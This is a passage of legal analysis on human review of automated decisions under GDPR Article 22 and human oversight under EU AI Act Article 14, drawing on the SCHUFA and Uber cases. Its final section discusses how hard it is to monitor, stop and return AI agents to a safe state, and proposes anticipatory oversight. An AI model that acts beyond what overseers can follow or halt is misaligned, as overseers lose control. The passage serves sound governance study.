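In *SCHUFA* the Court also had to decide how Article 22 applies when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, estimates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

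The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself a solely automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing under the rules on automated decisions. The ruling places the duties on the organisation that has the information. It left the German court to determine whether a national provision on scoring could authorise the practice under Article 22(2).

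Article 22 can therefore apply to an earlier automated step even when a person makes the final decision. If a bank's loan officer reads every application and signs every refusal but nearly always follows SCHUFA's score, SCHUFA has still made a solely automated decision.

The ruling's reach is less certain. Suppose an outside company supplied the benefits agency with its scores and the caseworker approved almost every flag. A court could apply *SCHUFA* to the company fairly easily, although the case concerned contracts. When the agency runs its own model, the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same form, because one organisation both calculates and decides. Treating the agency as deciding by machine because its staff draw strongly on its own scores would be a natural extension of the judgment, but it would go beyond the facts of the case. The Court also gave no figure for "strongly".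 An officer who follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 presumably draws strongly on it, but one who follows it in 80 may simply agree with it most of the time.

### Two cases against Uber

Uber has lost two important cases about deactivating drivers' accounts. The company said its employees had reviewed the decisions in one case, while the regulator found that nobody had reviewed them in the other.

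The first case reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud. The company said that its software only raised the suspicion and that members of a specialist risk team then examined the case. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court treated the deactivations in question as solely automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached those decisions, with a penalty for each day of delay.

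Uber lost because it could not show the court that the reviewers had influenced the decisions. The court made no finding that the reviewers were fictitious or wrong about the fraud. Two courts thus reached opposite results about the same team, largely because one required Uber to prove more than the other did.

The second case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a collective complaint on behalf of French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The complaint, which the association added to in 2021, covered 171 drivers. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the GDPR's "one-stop shop" procedure made the Dutch AP responsible for the investigation, in cooperation with the CNIL.

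On 21 August 2026 the AP announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP also found that Uber had not told them enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices, according to the AP.

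Uber's fine was about 1.85 percent of its 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so the fine was a little under half the maximum. The AP has not said how much of the fine relates to the automated decisions and how much to the failure to inform drivers.

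Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions and covers only one year out of five, so it is a poor guide to the total. But if Uber can show that employees reviewed the permanent deactivations, the most serious finding will be in doubt, and the judges will have to decide, as in 2023, whether those reviews counted as human involvement. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026.

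In both cases the company answered for the decisions. In its 2023 judgment, the court did not hold the risk team's members to account, although their work was the main issue. The AP addressed its fine to Uber B.V. and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc. This fits the first method Bovens describes for dealing with many hands, which is to treat the organisation as a single actor. It also supports the earlier point about Northtown, the hypothetical agency that was accountable although nobody there looked at individual cases. The forum that imposed the larger consequence found that no overseer had taken part in the decisions it examined.

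The drivers themselves have received less. The 2023 claimants won a right to information about their own cases. The fine, imposed six years after the complaint, does not compensate anyone. According to Sterling, the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, which had helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for damages.

The 2026 decision is by far the more expensive of the two, but it may be less useful as guidance, because a regulator that finds no human intervention does not have to say how much would have been enough. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. A company that took only this from the case would hire someone to look at its decisions, but would still not know how much human involvement is required.

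### The incentive to add a reviewer

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to involve a human reviewer. If the reviewer's involvement is enough that the decision is no longer made solely by machine, the article does not apply. The organisation then needs no exception, and the person affected loses the safeguards of Article 22(3), including the right to contest the decision.

If a bank uses software alone to refuse loans under the contract exception, each rejected customer can demand that a person reconsider. If an employee instead reads each application and confirms the refusal, and this review is just good enough to count as human involvement, the customer loses that right under Article 22. The employee might agree with the software 98 times in 100, so most rejected customers would get the same refusal as before but have fewer ways to challenge it.

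The customer can still request a copy of their data, have errors corrected and complain to the regulator, and other laws may offer an appeal. A benefits claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal however the agency reached its decision. Drivers and loan applicants often have no comparable remedy except a lawsuit, so losing the protections of Article 22(3) is worse for them.

Defenders of the article can fairly reply that token review does not count. An organisation cannot avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve". It has to provide a reviewer with authority and competence who considers the data, and someone whose case has been reviewed in this way before the decision has less need of a review afterwards. On this view the incentive is a merit of the law, because it pushes organisations to involve humans properly while they can still prevent harm.

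The reply works best when the reviewer knows everything the person affected would have said, but often she does not. A driver accused of taking needless detours may have been avoiding a closed road, and a claimant may have an employer's letter that never reached the file. Review before the decision relies on what the organisation has already collected, whereas Article 22(3) lets the person add to it. WP251 does not require the reviewer to hear the person first. So even careful review can remove a right to be heard without replacing it with an equivalent.

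Another problem is that Article 22 treats human involvement as either sufficient or insufficient, although real review varies by degrees. Once involvement crosses the threshold, the person loses all the safeguards of Article 22, even if the review is hardly better than one that falls just short. An organisation that wants to spend as little as possible will aim for the threshold, and will be tempted to stop slightly below it if it thinks nobody can tell.

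### How an outsider could prove that review was token

A claimant who suspects that the caseworker never opened her file can begin by asking the agency whether its decision was solely automated. The GDPR requires data controllers to disclose whether they make such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

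In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer could not pay. The customer wanted to know why, and the Court held that the person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough. The organisation could, for example, explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it relies on trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

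The Court linked explanation directly to accountability, reasoning that people need to understand a decision to contest it under Article 22(3). For example, a claimant who learns that the model used last month's payroll data can reply that her job has since ended.

Such an explanation, however, describes the machine, and can be complete without disclosing how long the caseworker spent on the file. The organisation also initially decides for itself whether its decisions are solely automated. If the agency believes, or chooses to believe, that its caseworkers' review counts as human involvement, it will answer that it makes no solely automated decisions, and may not explain the logic at all. The claimant would then have to show that the review was token to obtain the information that might help to show it.

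Nearly all the other evidence is in the organisation's hands too. Records of how long each file stayed open would help, as would the reviewers' instructions, training and any output targets. The rate of overrides proves little unless an outsider also knows how often the model is wrong, and that figure has to come from someone other than the caseworker. If the agency's model wrongly flags one claimant in ten and the caseworker notices half of these errors, she would override about 15 of the 300 flags each day. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of a whole day without an override is about one in five million, so a log with no overrides would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But if the model errs only once in a thousand flags, the same caseworker, still noticing half the errors, would have no overrides on about 86 percent of days.

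These difficulties make the burden of proof decisive. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires data controllers to be able to demonstrate their compliance, and WP251 advises them to record how much humans are involved and at what stage. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held Uber's silence about its reviewers against the company. If other courts do the same, outsiders need only raise a serious doubt that the review was more than token, and the organisation must then produce its reviewers' records or lose. This gives some support to premise 3, because an organisation that intends to rely on its reviewers has to keep evidence of what they do.

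Someone still has to bring the matter before a forum, and individuals seldom manage this alone. The French drivers had the support of a human rights association and a digital-rights group. Access requests are an important tool in such campaigns, and the EU is now reconsidering how far people may use them. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data protection rights. One change, as the Commission first drafted it, would let data controllers refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. That might make it harder for a deactivated driver to get evidence for an employment claim.

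### The proposal to rewrite the article

The same package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, would also change Article 22. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025 with the stated aim of simplifying EU digital law without lowering protection.

The Commission's draft made two changes to the article. It replaced the statement that people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that an organisation may base a significant decision solely on automated processing only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also widened the contract exception, so that a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

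The first change attracted much of the criticism, and Rijo describes it as an attempt to alter the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. Logically it changes little, because allowing these decisions only if one of three conditions holds forbids the same conduct as prohibiting them unless one holds. But courts also interpret a law in light of its purpose, and they might apply the conditions more generously if the article began with permission. Individuals would also lose the explicit right they now rely on.

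The second change seems more important in practice. Under the Working Party's narrow reading, a bank whose staff could assess loan applications may have trouble showing that it needs to automate them. The Commission's version would remove that obstacle, and many more solely automated decisions would become lawful.

This argument has some merit. A bank that can lawfully automate has less reason to install a nominal reviewer, and its customers keep the safeguards of Article 22(3). Baum and Laux's doubts about overseers who must click "approve" for each decision also support it. A customer might well prefer a real right to challenge a machine's refusal to the signature of someone who only glanced at it. But the right helps only those who use it. A customer who does not realise that software refused the loan, or who gives up easily, gets no human attention. Widening the exception therefore makes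 the duty to inform people, and the quality of the review that follows a challenge, much more important.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. The contract clause conflicted with guidelines that the EDPB had endorsed. Member states soon began to move away from the Commission's draft. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, welcomed a first compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU law, because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a second commentary, included data protection authorities among those whose concerns policymakers had heeded.

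The retreat was only partial. Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, again states that people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, except under specific conditions. But it keeps the Commission's view of contracts, under which the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the organisation from leaving it to the machine. Where several equally effective automated methods exist, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. A human decision thus no longer counts as the less intrusive alternative.

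So the draft restored the wording of a right but kept the change that would probably matter most to a bank. The legal weight of that change is debatable. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes that much of the Commission's reform has moved into recitals and guidance, and that recitals can influence interpretation but do not bind as articles do. If only the recital changed and the article kept its present wording, a court could still read "necessary" narrowly, although a bank's lawyers would certainly cite the recital.

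Governments did not adopt the June draft. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Public discussion of the agreement focused mainly on cookies, the training of AI on personal data and the definition of personal data. The June recital indicates where governments were heading on Article 22, but they had four more months to change it, so it cannot show what the October text does to the article.

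The European Parliament had not settled its own position by 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Its civil liberties and industry committees had published a joint draft report in June. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) describes that report as largely preserving safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating with the Council. The present Article 22, including the prohibition the Court found in it, remains in force until they agree on a text and it takes effect.

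## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and effective oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a system based on what it is for, however many people take part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person has taken a real part.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, binds anyone yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the pending changes to the GDPR. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*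 that a key reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the amendment did not change the article's wording. Because there are no fines or judgments under the article yet, it can be assessed only on its text and on what people expect of it.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use its provider intends for it. Annex I concerns product safety, while Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Software that proposes doses for an insulin pump could be high-risk under Annex I, because EU law already regulates medical devices. The benefits agency's model is high-risk under Annex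 III, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Adding a human to the decision process does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines state this explicitly, because human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose or area of use. An agency that hires a reviewer may therefore escape Article 22 of the GDPR, but not the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

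A provider can still take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class by concluding, before it goes on the market, that it poses no significant risk of harm under the conditions in Article 6(3). No authority reviews this assessment in advance. One condition covers software that compares completed human assessments with earlier patterns and is not meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only as support. A caseworker who learns that her finished assessment differs from her colleagues' may well change it, but Article 14 would not protect the claimant because the software would not count as high-risk. The agency could not use this exception for its own model, because the exception does not cover systems that profile people.

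### What the provider must make possible

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This aim applies particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

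Accountability is not part of this aim. An overseer who prevented every harm but never explained a decision to anyone would fulfil it completely. Article 14 can contribute to accountability only indirectly, through an overseer who had real control and can later be questioned about it.

Under Article 14(3), the provider may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An outside company that supplied the benefits agency's model might build in a warning that appears when a document in the file is newer than the payroll data. It might leave the agency to limit the number of files per caseworker, because that limit depends on the agency's staffing. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

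Article 14(4) then lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers.

| Provision | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the payroll data are a month old, and noticing if the number of flags doubles overnight |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remembering that she may trust a flag more than a letter |
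| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent probability or only a high rank |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Leaving a flagged claim in payment |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halting new suspensions while payments continue |

The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how far each one must go. The list also covers only what the overseer is able to do, so a provider could meet every item, sell the system to an agency whose caseworkers approve everything, and not obviously have broken the law.

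### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 requires a human to confirm each output before the deployer acts on it.

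Suppose a stadium's system wrongly matches a visitor with a banned fan, and each of two reviewers would miss such an error one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only one time in 25. But if the second reviewer can see that the first has confirmed the match, or if both look at the same blurred image, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will add much less. The value of this provision therefore depends largely on how separate the two checks are.

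The two-person rule has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it does not apply if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the people with the most to lose from a mistake may have only one reviewer. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems.

### What the deployer must do

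Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the agency built the model itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have both sets of duties.

Lawyers disagree about how much more a deployer must do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. They read Article 26's monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation and suspension of the system when serious risks arise, and they argue that the general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), by contrast, states in a guide to Article 14 that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement them.

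The Spanish reading fits the text better. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow those instructions. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for implementing the measures, which makes little sense unless the deployer has to implement them. Gardhouse and colleagues make a stronger case about the result, because a provider that wants to sell its system has little reason to write demanding instructions. If the instructions do not mention workload, a claimant who objects that reviewers spend ninety seconds on each file has to rely on the words "necessary support" in Article 26(2).

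Logs may help to settle such disputes. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year. The Act also has few provisions on recording what the human did. Article 12 expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification systems. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. An auditor could use those two entries and their timestamps to calculate how often the agency's caseworkers override the model and how long they take.

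### Explanations and fines

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply to systems used in critical infrastructure, or where EU law already provides such a right.

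Article 86 partly repairs a weakness in the GDPR because it applies even when a human made the final decision. The agency could not refuse an explanation on the grounds that it makes no solely automated decisions. A claimant who asks what role the model played might also learn that the caseworker follows it almost every time, although the article does not expressly require the agency to disclose how long the caseworker spent on the file. The article also does not entitle anyone to a new decision. In Bovens's terms, the deployer must explain itself to the person affected, who then needs another forum to impose consequences.

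The Act's fines fall on organisations. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that Article 16(a) obliges providers to meet a set of requirements that includes Article 14, and that Article 99(4) makes a breach of this obligation subject to a fine. Article 99(4) also covers deployers that breach Article 26. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* lists the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover. For large companies, the higher figure applies.

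A caseworker employed by the agency is neither a provider nor a deployer. If she approves 300 suspensions without opening a file, she may expose her employer to a fine under the Act, but not herself. A self-employed doctor who uses a diagnostic system on her own authority could be both overseer and deployer, because the definition of a deployer includes natural persons.

The agency may also escape a fine, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine its public authorities. In a country that exempts them, a benefits agency that breaches Article 26 might be ordered to change its practice but pay no fine. AESIA's guide places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system. The guide sensibly gives this as a reason to train them properly, but an employer could also quote it to a caseworker after a wrongful suspension.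 Article 14 does not make the caseworker liable, though she may still face civil liability or workplace discipline under other rules.

### How anyone would know that oversight is effective

What Article 14 requires depends on the meaning of "effective", which the Act does not define. Baum and Laux concede that a threshold is hard to set when there is no objective measure of "safe enough".

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that a 2026 commentary on the Act by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, examines the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. At the benefits agency, the caseworker has formal authority to leave a claim in payment, but her comprehension is poor if nobody has told her about the month-old data. Her working environment, with 299 other files waiting, is the worst of the three factors and the one a provider can do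 least about.

Fink also distinguishes between overseer roles that concern the output, the fairness of the process, and accountability. She argues that oversight works best when an organisation chooses among these roles in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. In her view, people are not very good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can listen to the person affected. If experiments bear out her view on accuracy, much of what Article 14 requires of overseers is work they do badly, and it contains no duty to hear anyone. Fink also warns that civil servants may be formally responsible for decisions they lack the time or understanding to influence, and that a deployer should not relax its other safeguards because a human is present.

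Three kinds of guidance are supposed to make "effective" more concrete, and none of them is finished.

The Commission's guidelines are the least helpful source on oversight so far. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft deals with which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that separate guidelines will cover the requirements themselves and the duties of providers and deployers. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

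European standards will probably matter more. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described the relevant standards as still in development. The German standards body DIN published a draft of the one on oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. In mid-November DIN still listed it as a draft.

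The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggest that the draft addresses overseers' working conditions as well as the controls they use. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. For biometric systems, it covers the independence of reviewers and technical means of blocking unreviewed identifications. Another clause concerns limits on the residual risk associated with measures that providers leave to deployers, which could stop a provider from shifting every difficult problem onto the caseworker.

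A standard can still require a test without setting a pass mark. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the approach to accuracy on these grounds, because the standard gives metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. If the standard on oversight follows the same pattern, a provider will have to test whether people over-rely on its system but will decide for itself how much over-reliance is acceptable. Most members of the committee that writes these standards come from industry.

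AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, is the most practical of the three. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. The guide's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can see whether staff notice. In one worked example, a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive suggests an amount out of line with the family's income and needs. The official should mark it as wrong and enter the correct range. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm a real family.

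Such a test would give a rough measure of effectiveness. If the agency planted 20 errors and a caseworker caught 12, her detection rate would be 60 percent, but with so few errors her true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 81 percent. The agency would also have to count how often she rejected correct outputs, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. It would have to give her ninety seconds a file, and even then she may find far fewer errors in ordinary work than on a quiet training day when she knows that some have been planted.

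### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

Article 14(4)(b), which addresses automation bias, is an odd provision for a law on product safety. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they could not find out why the legislature chose only this one. The Act does not mention, for example, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a human. The European Parliament at one point referred to experiments on over-reliance and called for training and safe design in response, but the final recitals leave this out.

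Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14(4)(b) places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, the complexity of the task, the social environment and the way a screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors, and the bias occurs in the deployer's offices. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one can plausibly read the two articles together, so that the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26(2) include awareness of the bias. A court might accept this reading, but the text does not require it.

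Awareness is also a weak remedy. A provider could treat Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to notify, and simply tell overseers in the manual that people tend to trust machines too much. The benefits agency's caseworker could know this and still rely too heavily on the system because she has 299 other files to review. Halving her workload might reduce the bias even if she became no more aware of it, but the wording of Article 14(4)(b) does not require that. Laux and Ruschemeier rely instead on Article 14(1). They argue that because oversight must be effective, a provider has to check whether its measures work and do more if awareness is not enough.

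They also see the opposite risk. A provider anxious to comply might design its system to flag its outputs as doubtful, leading overseers to reject too many of them. At the agency, more claimants would then keep receiving payments after losing their entitlement, and some would later face larger debts. The Act seems to tolerate this kind of error more readily, perhaps because a human still makes the decision.

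Enforcement would be difficult even against a careless provider, because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could infer its absence from overseers' over-reliance on the system, but a single wrong approval would not prove over-reliance, since the caseworker might have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. Showing a bias requires many decisions or an experiment, and re-enacting the agency's working day with test subjects would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now. A psychologist could examine the instructions, the training and the times recorded in the logs, and judge whether people working under those conditions were likely to pay attention.

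The regulator must also know what the right decision would have been, and this is sometimes disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about recruitment. A provider states that its system is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own standard. An overseer might still accept it, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If she does, it is hard to tell whether she over-relied on the system or judged well. This difficulty is smaller at the benefits agency, where the right decision depends on whether a claimant had a job that month, which is a matter of fact.

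Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty becomes more precise as knowledge improves. They focused on the standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU did amend it the following year, but left Article 14(4)(b) unchanged. The draft standard partly meets their proposal, with separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. But a testing clause does not by itself involve the deployer, and a provider that tests its screen on rested volunteers will learn little about how it will be used at the agency.

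### How one process can satisfy Article 22 and fail Article 14

An agency can comply with either article and breach the other, because Article 22 covers how the agency reached a decision about a particular claimant, while Article 14 covers whether people can keep the system as a whole under control.

Suppose the agency keeps its approval rule but hires 27 caseworkers instead of one, so that each has about 40 minutes per file. They read the documents, phone the claimant when something is unclear, and often continue payment on flagged claims. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because each decision now has meaningful human involvement. But the company that supplied the model has not disclosed the age of the payroll data or explained the scores, and it has built no way to stop the model or view its results across claims. Each caseworker sees about eleven files a day. If the model starts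 wrongly flagging many seasonal workers, no caseworker is likely to notice the pattern, and none could stop the model. The provider has therefore failed to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, even though a person carefully decided every claim.

Suppose that flags suspend claimants' payments at five o'clock unless somebody vetoes them. A small, well-trained team monitors the model, investigates samples, receives alerts about unusual patterns, and can reverse a suspension or stop all of them within minutes, as the provider designed the system to allow. This could well satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require anyone to approve individual outputs. But nobody considers most of the cases before payments stop, so those suspensions are solely automated, and Article 22 of the GDPR forbids them unless a statute with suitable safeguards authorises them.

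According to Baum and Laux, Article 22 of the GDPR seems to demand a human in the loop, whom they call a gate, while Article 14 demands one on the loop, whom they call a switch. On their account, a caseworker who rubber-stamps each file can satisfy the wording of Article 22 while providing no oversight under Article 14. This is true of the wording alone, but the data protection authorities, in their guidelines, and the Amsterdam court, in its judgment against Uber, both looked for real influence. The agency's current practice of giving one caseworker ninety seconds per file would probably fail both articles.

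Laux and Ruschemeier argue from *SCHUFA* that an organisation could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Even a trained caseworker who knows about automation bias may follow the model almost every time.

The guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses. It advises against relying on later correction because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse, which is a good reason in the case of benefit suspensions. Baum and Laux would answer that someone who has to act in every case becomes part of the process and may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest that where one person must fill both roles, someone at a higher level should review the overall pattern. A benefits agency could combine the two approaches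 by having caseworkers decide individual claims and a separate team monitor the model. This would cost more than either arrangement alone, but it is the only one of these designs that plausibly satisfies both articles without a special statute.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions itself, with little supervision. Suppose the agency replaces its model with an agent that investigates each claim. It searches registers, writes to employers, compares the replies, updates the file and suspends the payment. If it handles 300 claims a day and takes 40 steps for each, it takes 12,000 steps a day. A single caseworker checking them all would have a little over two seconds for each step.

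Article 14 applies to this agent because of the work it does. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but many will not be high-risk, and nobody has a duty under Article 14 to make sure people can oversee those. A general-purpose assistant sold for office work may fall outside Article 14 until a customer starts using it to screen job applicants.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. Overseers must be able to follow the system's actions in real time, but agents may act faster than people can read and may interact with other agents. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, but an automatic shutdown works only if somebody has specified in advance which events should trigger it, and agents often meet situations nobody foresaw. The article also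 presupposes a safe state to which the system can return. If the benefits agent has stopped a payment but not yet sent the letter explaining why, halting it then leaves the claimant without the money or an explanation. If it has already written to her employer, the employer knows that she claims benefits, and stopping the agent cannot undo that.

The provider may also lack the necessary information. A company that builds an agent on another firm's general-purpose model must help overseers understand the agent's limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough detail for this. Monitoring an agent closely enough for oversight to be effective may also defeat the purpose of using one, which is that it acts without constant attention.

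The agency could meet part of this by ordinary means, letting the agent gather evidence but requiring a caseworker to approve the suspension itself, the step that harms the claimant most. But she would judge the case on a file the agent had compiled, and she would find it hard to notice that the agent had failed to request a document.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept much of this diagnosis. They agree that watching each action defeats the point of an agent, and that reviewing overall results comes too late to prevent some harms. They propose exercising much of the oversight before the agent starts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to a human. The agenda also determines when humans intervene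 while the agent is running. Afterwards, the person in charge checks the records against the agenda and revises it for the next round.

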